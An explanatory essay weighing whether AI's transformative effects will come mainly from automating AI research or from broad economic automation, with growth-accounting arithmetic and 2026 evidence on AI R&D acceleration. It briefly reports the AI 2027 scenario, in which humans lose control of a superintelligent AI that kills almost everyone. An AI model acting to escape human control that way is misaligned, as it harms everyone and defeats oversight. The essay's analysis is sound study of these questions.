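# Whether AI's transformative effects will come mainly from automated research or from wide use across the economy

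## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence could transform the world economy mainly by automating research or mainly by automating ordinary work. In the first case, AI systems take over the jobs of scientists and engineers, especially those who build AI, and the resulting discoveries speed up everything else. In the second, they take over tasks in offices, shops and factories, and growth comes from the amount of work they do. Almost everyone in the debate expects some of both, but they disagree about which will matter more and which will come first. The answer affects how much warning the public would get and where a government should look for the signs.

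In the automated-research scenario, a company runs the equivalent of a million AI researchers in its own data centres. Each model they build arrives sooner than the last and is a better researcher. Shops and hospitals carry on as before, and most people learn that anything has happened only when the company releases a system far ahead of whatever they have used. In the wide-use scenario, AI spreads through the labour market over ten or twenty years. Call centres cut staff first, then accountancy firms, then warehouses, and each round of job losses makes the news. By the time AI transforms medicine or physics, voters have lived with it for years and hold strong opinions.

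The research-centred view is that AI's largest effects will come from automating research, starting with AI research. The deployment-centred view is that they will come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy.

### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave the deployment-centred view its best-known statement in March 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Both worked at its publisher, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and forecasts its course. They think a technology that could do all research and development would raise annual economic growth by at least a few percentage points even if people used it for nothing else, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use.

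Those who expect wide use to matter more estimate that explicit research, the work that firms and governments fund and record as research and development, accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. They argue that most of its benefit goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so an AI developer seeking revenue has more profitable uses for its systems. They also don't expect AI to automate research early, because scientists handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course, and an AI able to do all of that could already do most other jobs. They think AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, which better software cannot supply.

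Erdil and Barnett describe a "general automation explosion" in which developers build more computing infrastructure, AI systems become able to do more tasks, firms put them to work, and the larger economy invests in more of everything. They expect the change to be spread over many occupations and easy to see. They argue that most of the acceleration would come from work outside research, even after AI can do research as well as any scientist.

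Some readers took the essay to mean that innovation hardly matters. Erdil rejected that reading in an interview for the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Close Are We to AGI?* He said that sustained growth needs more labour, more capital and better technology together, and that research is essential in the same way as the others. He added that if people had done research since 1700 without adding to their stock of buildings and machines, they would still be very poor.

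His long timelines follow from the same view. On the podcast he described GATE, Epoch AI's model of how investment in computing power leads to automation, which on its default settings reaches full automation in 10 to 15 years. He thought a slowdown around 2030 more likely, because developers would run out of money to keep expanding their training runs at the current rate. In another essay that year he put his median for the full automation of remote work, meaning work that can be done from home, at about 20 years. He estimated that the world spends some $20 trillion a year on wages for such work, and noted that Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if its growth rate held. Growth that fast usually slows, so he added more than a decade. He still gave a 30 per cent chance to full remote automation within ten years, and about 10 per cent to AI software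 progress speeding up tenfold for some months while the stock of chips stayed nearly constant.

### The view they attack

Erdil and Barnett name three heads of AI companies as their opponents and summarize their views as follows. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists five ways AI could benefit humanity in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a more mixed view. He compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but expects AI's effect on science to surpass everything else. The three were arguing that the benefits could be very large, so it is a little unfair to treat them as having divided those benefits between research and other work. Erdil also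 notes on the podcast that they stress research in general, which is broader than claiming that AI will automate its own development.

That narrower claim is the core of the research-centred view. The view's main theorists outside the companies include Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its fullest recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). They describe a software feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's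 computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in AI research strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues say the evidence for one is preliminary, but they expect AI research to be among the first jobs automated because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success, and is done by the companies that build the automating systems.

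Forethought's Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish the software loop from wider loops in which AI also improves chip technology and, in the widest loop, builds up the whole industrial base that makes chips. The widest loop is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect. The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism but disagree about how far software alone can go before the rest of the economy must also contribute.

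*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave a timeline for the research-centred view. In it, a leading company uses its AI to speed up its own AI research, and by the end of 2027 it has a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly everything. In the darker of the two endings, humans lose control of this AI, and by 2030 it has killed almost everyone.

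### Who has taken which side, and what they stand to gain

Chan and colleagues, 22 people in all, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Davidson and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. AI companies have a stake in the research-centred view because they sell AI and would like it to improve itself, and because investors will pay more for a company that may be close to that. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, though it asks readers of *Research acceleration* (2026) not to take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue full self-improvement.

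AI companies can also have reasons to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic, for example, has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI makes its research fast enough to fit two years of progress into one, which gives it a reason not to say it has reached that point. In August 2026 it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, checked this against private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in the papers for its stock-market flotation that it has crossed the threshold, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI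 stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors). METR has interests too, though smaller ones. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

On the other side, Erdil and Barnett left Epoch AI and, with Tamay Besiroglu, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data meant to enable "the full automation of the economy". If AI must learn each kind of work from rich examples of that work, Mechanize sells what AI developers will need most. The founders' belief probably came before the business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks they are wrong on most of the important points, writes in *You Better Mechanize* that their decision to start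 the company is an unsurprising result of what they believed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) have since extended the argument in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, contending that medicine is held back less by a shortage of medical research than by a world economy too small to support it.

Reed (2026) is a different sort of sceptic, who grants in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI may come to automate AI research but doubts that this would be enough for superintelligence across all fields.

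### Labour, capital and productivity

Much of the argument uses the economists' way of dividing up growth. They credit part of it to labour, part to capital (machines, buildings, software), and give the name total factor productivity to whatever remains. Take an imaginary country where wages make up 60 per cent of income and the owners of capital receive the other 40. In one year its labour grows by 1 per cent, its capital by 3 per cent and its output by 3 per cent. The usual method weights each input by its share of income:

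- labour explains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points of the growth;
- capital explains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points;
- total factor productivity is the remaining 1.2 points.

Output per worker rose by about 2 per cent. Capital deepening, the growth in equipment per worker, accounted for 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 points of that, and total factor productivity accounted for the other 1.2. Research is counted only within total factor productivity, alongside better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods, which is why Erdil calls its contribution a fraction of a fraction. The method may not identify where growth began, because a new invention can prompt investment that the accounts credit to capital.

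The weights are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. In America the elasticity of output with respect to labour is roughly 0.6, so 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.6 per cent more output. Doubling the workforce while keeping the same machines would multiply output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Writers at Epoch AI think the elasticity for research is probably about a fifth as large. At 0.12, doubling research would raise output by about 9 per cent.

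An elasticity of substitution describes something else, namely how easily one input can stand in for another. If it is 0.7 between workers and machines, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 7 per cent more machines per worker. The value 1 is a dividing line. Consider a bakery where bakers and ovens count equally, and hire more bakers without buying another oven. The standard formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function, gives these results:

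| Elasticity of substitution | Bread with 10 times the bakers | With 100 times | With unlimited bakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 times as much | 3.7 times | never more than 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce input eventually caps output. If the bakers are AI researchers and the ovens are chips, the top row shows the main reason Erdil and Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion. They borrow the value 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing and admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

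### What makes a feedback loop accelerate

In a feedback loop, an output becomes an input. Most such loops fade. A loop accelerates only if each improvement helps enough to make the next one come sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find.

For AI research, the balance depends on one number, the returns to research effort, or r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose also that the latest doubling of cumulative effort took 12 months.

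If r is 1, the workforce doubled over those months. The next doubling needs twice as much research, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes another 12 months. If r is 0.5, the workforce grew only 1.4-fold, and the next two doublings take about 17 and then 24 months. If r is 2, the workforce quadrupled, and they take 6 months and then 3. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that progress fades when r is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above it, for as long as r stays there. They add that a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and training runs that take months could each slow the loop even when r is high.

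The deployment-centred view relies on an economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this loop within the AI industry, where revenue buys computing power. In the wider economy the loop has always faded, because people can reinvest output in machines but not in more people. Doubling the capital in the imaginary country above raises output by only 32 per cent, so each further round of investment yields less. If AI systems could do all the labour, investment would increase workers and machines together. Doubling both would double output, which would keep the loop at a steady pace, and any productivity gains from larger scale would make it accelerate. Erdil and Barnett therefore think growth could become ten or more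 times faster than it is today.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at the leading companies, though people still directed it. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself, but outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores as a speed-up of only 1.4 times, because one unusually large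 training run may have caused a one-off jump, and the scores cover tasks that are easy to grade. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, though Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) records the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Whole research projects remained much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gain. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The economic loop was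 also operating, and Todd put the combined revenue growth of the leading companies, excluding Google, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he could see.

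## What it means for effects to come "mainly" from one source

Both feedback loops were turning by late 2026, so the two sides mostly disagree about which matters more. "Matters more" can mean at least four things:

- value: whether research or ordinary work adds more to what the economy produces;
- growth: which of them adds more to the yearly rate at which output rises;
- timing: which comes first;
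- power and safety: which does more to decide who can dominate whom, and whether people keep control of AI.

Different meanings of "mainly" can give different answers for the same economy. Suppose an economy would not grow without AI. In year 1, AI researchers start work, and their discoveries raise output by 1 per cent every year. In year 3, AI takes over all office paperwork, which raises output once by 20 per cent. Research comes first, but office automation adds more to each year's output from then until year 19, and more to cumulative output until year 33. Research adds more to growth in every year except year 3. These figures don't measure who holds power. If one company owns the AI researchers while thousands of firms share the office systems, research could matter more for power even in year 3, when it has added only 3 per cent to output.

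Erdil and Barnett's title refers to "value", but they also expect ordinary jobs to be automated first and broad automation to do the most "at every moment in time" to speed up economic, medical and technological progress. Barnett posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 22 April 2025, and when readers objected he stated the claim more narrowly. He proposed comparing elasticities, and said that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating the rest of labour.

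That is a claim about value, and it leads to a claim about growth only when combined with a forecast of how fast each kind of labour will expand. With Barnett's elasticities of 0.6 for ordinary labour and 0.12 for research, doubling ordinary labour multiplies output by about 1.5, while a hundredfold increase in research multiplies it by about 1.7. Those who expect millions of AI researchers where companies now employ thousands can therefore accept these elasticities and still expect research to add more.

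Even when effects are measured by economic value, the kind of work that adds more in total can differ from the kind in which one more worker would add more. By Epoch AI's published figures, 1 per cent more ordinary labour adds five times as much output as 1 per cent more research, but it costs 20 times as much because the wage bill is that much larger. Research therefore adds four times as much per dollar. If an AI system could do either job equally well, society would gain most by putting the first few AI workers on research. That advantage would disappear once research labour had quadrupled relative to the rest, and after that about five in every six new AI workers would be better employed in other jobs. This calculation treats the gains from research as immediate and ignores who receives them.

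Timing is ambiguous too, because the first job AI starts to change may not be the first it takes over completely. Erdil and Barnett are mostly concerned with complete takeover. Chris Leong objected that they neglect people and AI doing research together, which could speed up science well before AI can do a scientist's whole job. In *Chris Leong's Quick takes* (2019), an Effective Altruism Forum thread he was still adding to in 2026, he wrote that their essay had some strong analysis but that its framing would leave most readers more confused. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* forecasts that AI will change researchers' work gradually and that of teachers and fiction writers more abruptly. On this forecast, developers' best staff would concentrate on skills useful for AI research for a year or two, and nobody would do much to draw out the models' abilities in other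 fields. Research would change first, but most people would see little until AI changed their own jobs.

### Dividing credit between linked causes

Suppose automated researchers build a model that then does everyone's office work, raising a country's output from $1,000 billion to $1,300 billion a year. Firms pay $240 billion a year to use the model: $210 billion for the machines that run it and $30 billion to the developer for its research. The firms and their customers keep the other $60 billion of the gain. Going by payments alone, research accounts for $30 billion, a tenth of the gain. Its share rises to 30 per cent if it is also credited with the $60 billion, on the grounds that this comes from better technology.

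The alternative is to ask what would have happened without the automated researchers. If nobody else could have built the model, the whole $300 billion a year disappears, and research deserves 100 per cent of the credit. But by the same test, the machines also deserve 100 per cent, and so do the firms that put the model to work, since a model that nobody uses adds nothing. If human researchers would have built it three years later, the automated ones added three years of gains, worth $900 billion, and nothing after that.

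Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they try to say how much of a disease is due to each of its causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine 2006) explains that the shares for different causes, calculated separately, usually add up to more than 100 per cent, because lowering blood pressure, for example, would prevent some of the same heart attacks as lowering cholesterol. The total has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* gives an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The lamp won't light if any one of them is missing, so each is 100 per cent responsible and the shares add up to 500 per cent.

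Levine thinks the share of an effect attributed to a cause means little unless we can name an action that would remove the cause and say what else that action would change. For example, persuading people to eat less and surgically removing their fat would both reduce obesity but would not save the same number of lives. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that mainly causes intellectual disability, requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, an ingredient of most proteins. *Educational note*, an article on types of cause, classes the genes and the diet as each necessary but neither sufficient. Asking what percentage of the disease is genetic is fruitless, but doctors can still treat it by changing the diet.

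The same approach works for AI. A government could ban developers from using AI in their research, or allow that but ban firms from using the resulting model in offices. In the imaginary country, the research ban costs $900 billion because it causes a three-year delay, while the office ban costs $300 billion for every year it lasts. The office ban therefore does more damage if it lasts longer than three years, which a percentage share of the credit would not have shown.

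The share of an effect credited to a cause also depends on how broadly one defines the cause. In Levine's extreme example, being over 15 could count as a risk factor for breast cancer, and it would then account for 100 per cent of cases while explaining nothing about the disease. If "research" includes every improvement to a product or method, it will account for nearly all productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett use a narrow definition that covers only explicit research, and they count building infrastructure for experiments as ordinary work. Much of the disagreement between the two views may come from this choice of definition.

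Some work belongs under both headings. Automating software engineering, for example, can both accelerate AI and automate office work. In May 2025 Leong attacked Mechanize for setting out to do this when, in Leong's view, it was already happening fast enough. Barnett replied that he thought a software intelligence explosion was unlikely, so the gains from automating software engineers came mostly from the significant and growing share of white-collar wages they account for. Leong, who saw the product as a way to accelerate AI, then asked why anyone would want to do that when AI was already moving so fast.

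Two causes can together produce an effect that neither produces alone. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models growth in an economy where firms use data to automate more tasks. Growth stays finite if the economy accumulates only data or only capital, but output becomes infinite within a finite time if it accumulates both. Although no real economy could reach infinite output, the result marks the point where growth runs away. Removing either data or capital prevents the runaway growth, so by that test each is responsible for all of it.

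The office example also assumes that automated AI researchers can build a model that is good at office work. If Reed is right to doubt this, they might produce a better AI researcher that is no better at office work. Someone would then also have to teach it office jobs, and that teaching would be another necessary cause.

Over longer periods, the test of removing a cause seems to favour research. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, says that living standards have risen by about 2 per cent a year mainly because people found new ways of doing things. In 1850 the journey from Illinois to California took five or six months in a covered wagon. A jet now makes it in under five hours, which no number of extra wagons could have achieved. Erdil's example of research without new machines applies the same test by removing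 the machines instead. Both examples are probably right, so neither can show what share of the effect came from each cause.

### Gains that GDP misses

Output is also an incomplete measure of value. Suppose AI researchers discover a pill that cures a fatal disease of old age, and a million patients pay $1,000 each for it. GDP rises by $1 billion at most, and it may fall if hospitals stop selling a more expensive treatment. If each patient gains ten healthy years and values each year at $100,000, the gain in welfare is $1 trillion, a thousand times the sales.

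Leong objected to Erdil and Barnett's economic framing. He wrote that if AI cured cancer, the value to humanity would probably far exceed the economic value, and that cutting carbon emissions would do little for productivity in the short term. He called it absurd to criticise Amodei, Hassabis and Altman for not engaging with a purely economic question that they had mostly not set out to answer. The complaint is fair, particularly since Erdil and Barnett say that research would not be the most valuable use of AI "socially or economically", and a cure for cancer has social value.

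A commenter pressed Barnett on whether an end to ageing and disease would be worth more to him personally than automation, and wondered whether he believed in superintelligence at all. Barnett answered that he was unsure what the term meant, but that he expected AI to match or exceed human performance in virtually every domain in the long run. He did not see how this showed that research would be the main source of value. He also distinguished research from technological progress, which needs infrastructure, tools and other people's labour, both to run experiments and to spread inventions. On this reasoning, much of the credit for a cure belongs to the factories that make it and the clinics that give it to patients.

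Barnett addresses how to assign credit but still measures value by output. Someone who measures value in years of life could agree with him about the credit due to factories and clinics and still think a cure is the best thing AI could produce. But measuring value by welfare would not always make research look more valuable. If AI gave every poor country enough competent doctors, they would save many lives with existing medicines, and GDP would understate that gain too.

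### Small in output, large in power

Suppose a government spends a thousandth of GDP on AI research aimed at breaking into other countries' computer networks. GDP hardly changes, but the government may become able to turn off a rival's electricity.

Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Erdil and Barnett, argued that automated research could matter more strategically even if broad automation contributed more to economic growth. Automating research in AI, chip design, cyber operations and military technology would raise national power more than automating labour in general. Competition between states would probably push them to strengthen their militaries and the industries behind them before they improved life for consumers. The contributor conceded that this might require a government with a large say in how AI develops, which may never exist, but still thought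 it more likely than not that automating AI research would be "the main game", with wider automation following from it.

The argument seems stronger for a sudden advantage than for a long rivalry. A state whose economy has doubled can pay for twice as many ships and drones, so in a contest that lasts a decade, the ordinary use of AI in factories could matter more than a lead in research.

For safety, the speed of change matters as well as its size. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. This could happen inside one company while GDP barely moved, and regulators might have months to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken years.

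Leong asked Barnett whether he thought a software intelligence explosion unlikely enough to "bet the house on it". Barnett had already said that he would favour faster AI development even if he expected one, because it would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. But the odds matter a great deal to anyone who does see such a harm. Erdil put the chance of a tenfold speed-up in software progress at about 10 per cent. A forecaster of AI revenue can reasonably concentrate on the other 90 per cent, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has to plan for the speed-up.

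Broad automation could also end in disaster. One reader, who sympathised with Erdil and Barnett's conclusion but rejected most of their argument, described automated industry growing by 40 per cent a year. Everyone becomes rich at first, but in the following decade the machines consume the living world. This reader thought that both sceptics and pessimists give this scenario too little attention compared with stories in which AI kills everyone within a month.

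### Which evidence bears on which question

Evidence that settles one of the four questions can leave the others open. The main subjects of the dispute bear on them as follows:

| Subject | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| How much of past growth came from research | Value, growth |
| Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating | Growth, power and safety |
| The need for computing power and chips | Growth, timing, power and safety |
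| Which jobs AI can take over first | Timing |
| Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work | Value, timing |
| What AI learns from use in the real economy | Value, timing |
| Adoption, revenue and laboratory spending so far | Value, timing |
| Growth models that contain both research and ordinary work | Value, growth |
| Consequences for safety and governance | Power and safety |
| The balance of all the evidence | All four |

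## How much of economic growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett estimate that research supplied only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Their estimate combines official statistics with one academic paper, so a reader can check each step.

### The calculation step by step

The figures in Epoch AI's essay are yearly averages for American business between 1988 and 2022:

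1. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year.
2. Total factor productivity grew by about 0.8 per cent a year, and capital deepening supplied about half of the growth in labour productivity.
3. Research that private firms paid for supplied about 0.2 of the 0.8 points.
4. Public research supplied about a quarter of the 0.8 points, which is another 0.2.
5. All research therefore supplied 0.4 points, and 0.4 divided by 1.9 is 21 per cent.

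Steps 1 to 3 rely on the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures American productivity. The table compares them with the 2024 and latest (2026) editions of BLS's *Total Factor Productivity*.

| Percentage points a year | Erdil and Barnett, 1988–2022 | BLS in 2024, for 1987–2022 | BLS in 2026, for 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| From capital deepening | about half | 0.9 | 0.9 |
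| of which research that firms own | not counted separately | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| From a more skilled workforce | not given | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| From total factor productivity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| of which spillovers from private research | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The essay's figures hold up. Its 1.9 per cent for productivity growth matches the BLS average for a period ending in 2023, though the average to 2022 is 2.0 per cent. Rounding matters more than the choice of end year. The published 0.2 points for private research's contribution could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so private research might account for anywhere from 8 to 13 per cent of productivity growth.

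### What the private figure leaves out

When a drug company invents a treatment, it earns money from it, and a competitor may study the treatment and develop a better one. BLS calls the first company's earnings the direct return and the competitor's gain a spillover. Its 0.2 points include only spillovers. The table lists the direct return separately, as the 0.1 within capital deepening, because the national accounts treat research as an asset that a firm owns, like a building. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, BLS tells readers to count both to get the total effect.

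The Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, allows a more precise figure for the direct return. BLS's index of that return rose from 96.833 in 1987 to 101.602 in 2022, or 0.14 per cent a year, according to FRED's *Private Business Sector*. Adding this to Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points raises the contribution of research to 0.54 points, or 27 per cent of productivity growth.

The spillovers themselves are an estimate that depends on an assumption. In BLS's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), the agency sets out its formula:

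contribution to growth = rate of return × increase in the stock of research ÷ last year's output

BLS assumes a 30 per cent return on research, based on its review of many studies of industries, firms and individual projects. If the true return were 45 per cent, its estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Its research stock also covers only research that American firms paid for. Those firms learn from foreign research too, so some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to better management or the spread of known methods may come from that research.

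### Public research

For public research, the essay relies on Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), *The Returns to Government R&D*. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They kept the changes that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy and tracked productivity afterwards. Extra civilian research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. After accounting for the roads, schools and other public building that grew at the same time, they concluded that a 1 per cent increase in government research capital raises business productivity by about 0.11 per cent.

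In the 2023 version they credited government research with about a quarter of total factor productivity growth since the war, and in their December 2025 revision they lowered this to a fifth. Erdil and Barnett use the 2023 share, but the change hardly affects the 20 per cent estimate, because the revised contributions for 1990–2009 and 2010–2021 are both 0.19 points a year.

The result depends a good deal on the space race, and becomes much less certain when Fieldhouse and Mertens drop the late 1950s and early 1960s from their data. They also couldn't tell whether military research helps or harms productivity, so they set its effect at zero. That is probably too low, since military money helped develop the computer and the Internet.

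BLS assumes a return of only 10 per cent on public research, because most university and government research has no commercial aim, though it admits that it had essentially one study to go on. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140 to 210 per cent for civilian research. The two figures are based on somewhat different measures of the research stock, but that can't explain such a large gap. If BLS is right, public research probably adds less than 0.1 points a year to growth. Erdil and Barnett add BLS's figure for private research to a public figure that BLS would reject. Fieldhouse and Mertens have much better evidence, so this choice seems reasonable, but the public part of the estimate could be badly wrong in either direction.

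### Does spending match the shares?

Erdil and Barnett look for confirmation in national spending. Capital deepening explains about 50 per cent of productivity growth and private research about 10 per cent, so if the two face equally steep diminishing returns, investment should be about five times as large as research spending. They put investment at $5 trillion a year and private research at $1 trillion, which matches that ratio.

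The research figure looks too high. The National Science Foundation estimated total American research spending, public and private, at roughly $0.9 trillion in 2022, and firms paid for about three-quarters of it. The $5 trillion also appears to include research, because the national accounts now count research as investment. After both corrections, the ratio is about six to one, which is still close.

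But this match is poor evidence of what research is worth to the economy. Firms decide how much to spend based on what they expect to earn, but the 0.2 points are gains that go to other firms. The proper comparison is between research's direct return of 0.14 points and the roughly 0.76 points that other capital contributes, a ratio of 1 to 5.4. This ratio also fits the spending, but it would do so however large the spillovers were, because BLS weights each kind of capital by the income its owner should earn from it.

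Economists estimate the social return on research, which is the yearly gain to everyone from an extra dollar spent on it. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that estimated a 55 per cent return for private research. Subtracting 16 points for depreciation, the rate Fieldhouse and Mertens use for government research, leaves 39 per cent, compared with an average return on capital of about 7 per cent. Research may account for a small share of growth because firms and governments spend little on it, even though each dollar has a high return.

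Erdil and Barnett call this reply "not a priori implausible", but they doubt that research could explain most of total factor productivity growth, which varies over time and between countries for many other reasons. The variation over time supports them. Total factor productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year in 2000–2007 and by only 0.6 per cent in 2007–2019, according to BLS, while growth in firms' research capital slowed only from 4.1 to 3.7 per cent. The variation between countries is weaker evidence, since most countries grow largely by adopting what others have invented.

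### Checking the elasticities

The share of past growth that came from research depends on how fast research was growing at the time, so elasticities are more useful for judging AI's effects. They are about 0.6 for labour and perhaps a fifth of that for research.

The labour figure can be checked against BLS data, which show that from 1987 to 2025 labour input grew by 1.4 per cent a year, capital input by 3.4 per cent and the weighted average of the two by 2.1 per cent. That average implies a weight of about 0.65 on labour. Growth accountants treat this weight as the elasticity of output with respect to labour, which is reasonable if competition makes wages reflect what workers add to output.

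Erdil and Barnett don't derive their figure for research, but the contributions above give a similar one. Research added 0.54 points a year while firms' research capital grew by roughly 4.7 per cent a year, and dividing the first by the second gives between 0.11 and 0.12. Other studies find higher figures. Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe, whose study of 16 rich countries BLS relied on, estimated 0.13 for business research and 0.17 for public research, or 0.30 together.

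Erdil and Barnett also get about 0.3 when they use the figures of Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that ideas are becoming harder to find. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains the model behind this. (He is one of Bloom's co-authors, and a different economist from the Benjamin Jones of the covered-wagon example.) If A is the stock of ideas and R the number of researchers, then

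growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much of an increase in researchers remains effective after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When productivity, A, grows steadily, it is proportional to R^(λ/β), where R is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, American data fit a β of about 3. The elasticity of productivity with respect to the number of researchers is then a third, so doubling that number eventually raises productivity by 26 per cent.

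Erdil and Barnett consider this case generous because it assumes that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, they point out, the elasticity of output with respect to research is only half that for labour. But the wage bill for ordinary work is much larger than spending on research, so under this assumption an extra dollar spent on research would add ten times as much output as an extra dollar spent on other work, instead of four times.

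### Capital that research brings with it

Growth accounting can credit machines with much of an invention's effect. In the imaginary country where wages are 60 per cent of income, suppose that firms invest a fixed fraction of their output, and an invention lets them make 10 per cent more with the same workers and machines. Because output rises by 10 per cent, firms can afford 10 per cent more machines. Those machines raise output by another 4 per cent, which pays for more machines, which add 1.6 per cent, and so on. The total increase approaches 17 per cent. An accountant records 10 points of it as total factor productivity and the other 7 as capital deepening, although firms would have built none of the extra machines without the invention.

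BLS acknowledges the problem, noting that growth accounting "looks at only proximate influences on productivity growth". Standard growth theory offers a correction, which is to divide the contribution of research by the weight on labour. Using BLS's weight of 0.65, the American figures become:

| What counts as the contribution of research | Points a year | Share of productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
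| Private and public spillovers (Erdil and Barnett) | 0.40 | 20% |
| Spillovers and firms' direct return | 0.54 | 27% |
| Spillovers and the capital they induce | 0.62 | 31% |
| Spillovers, direct return and the capital they induce | 0.83 | 42% |

The last row seems the best answer to how much slower growth would have been without growth in research, though it assumes that investment responds fully. In fact, American capital has grown faster than output, by 3.4 per cent a year against 2.9, so something besides higher output was encouraging investment. Cheaper computers are an obvious candidate, and they also owe much to research.

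This objection roughly doubles the share of past growth due to research, but it does not change Erdil and Barnett's comparison of elasticities, because extra workers attract capital just as research does. Once firms have had time to add offices and machines, doubling labour doubles output, while doubling research raises it by 15 per cent if research has an elasticity of 0.12. Labour's elasticity is still five times that of research, so the objection is much stronger against their account of the past than against their forecast.

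### Accounts that begin with ideas

In Jones's model of growth, any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine. A million workers need a million computers, but one spreadsheet program can serve them all. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more researchers produce more ideas.

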